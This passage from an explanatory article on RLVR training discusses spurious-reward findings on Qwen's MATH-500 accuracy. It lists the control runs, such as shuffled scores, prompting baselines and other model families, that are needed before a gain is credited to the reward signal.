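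Shao and colleagues' experiments with correct rewards further test the simplest-signal thesis. The model also used more code at first, but code became less common as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. Training may therefore reinforce the simplest signal first and then move beyond it, at least when the reward can eventually distinguish that signal from correctness.

### Crediting a gain to the scorer

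Correct rewards raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 accuracy by 29.1 points, only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. The 7.7-point difference is the better measure of what the scorer's information added, because the gain over the untrained model also includes whatever the training procedure brings out by itself.

The amount of information in a score doesn't determine its effect. An inverted verdict carries exactly as many bits as a correct one, because anyone who knows about the inversion can undo it. But GRPO always reinforces the outputs with higher rewards, so inverted verdicts move the model in the wrong direction.

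A study that credits a gain to its scorer therefore needs several control runs, each of which tests another explanation.

| Control | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| The same training with shuffled scores | The training procedure produced the gain without information from the scores |
| The original model with a good prompt | Training only taught a format or style |
| A model from another family | The gain depends on one family's habits |
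| Problems newer than the model's training data | The model recalled the answers |
| New tests or measurements for the winner | The search overfitted or picked a lucky score |

In training, shuffling the real scores among the attempts at each problem is a better control than assigning scores by coin toss. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, neither the real scores nor the shuffled ones produce a reward update. Coin tosses usually would, so the control run would train on problems from which the real run learned nothing.

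Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed the claims of several RLVR papers, including Shao and colleagues', and argue that training should at least beat a standard prompt with a few worked examples. That comparison takes almost no effort. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends meaningless rewards as a routine control, along with tests on several model families.
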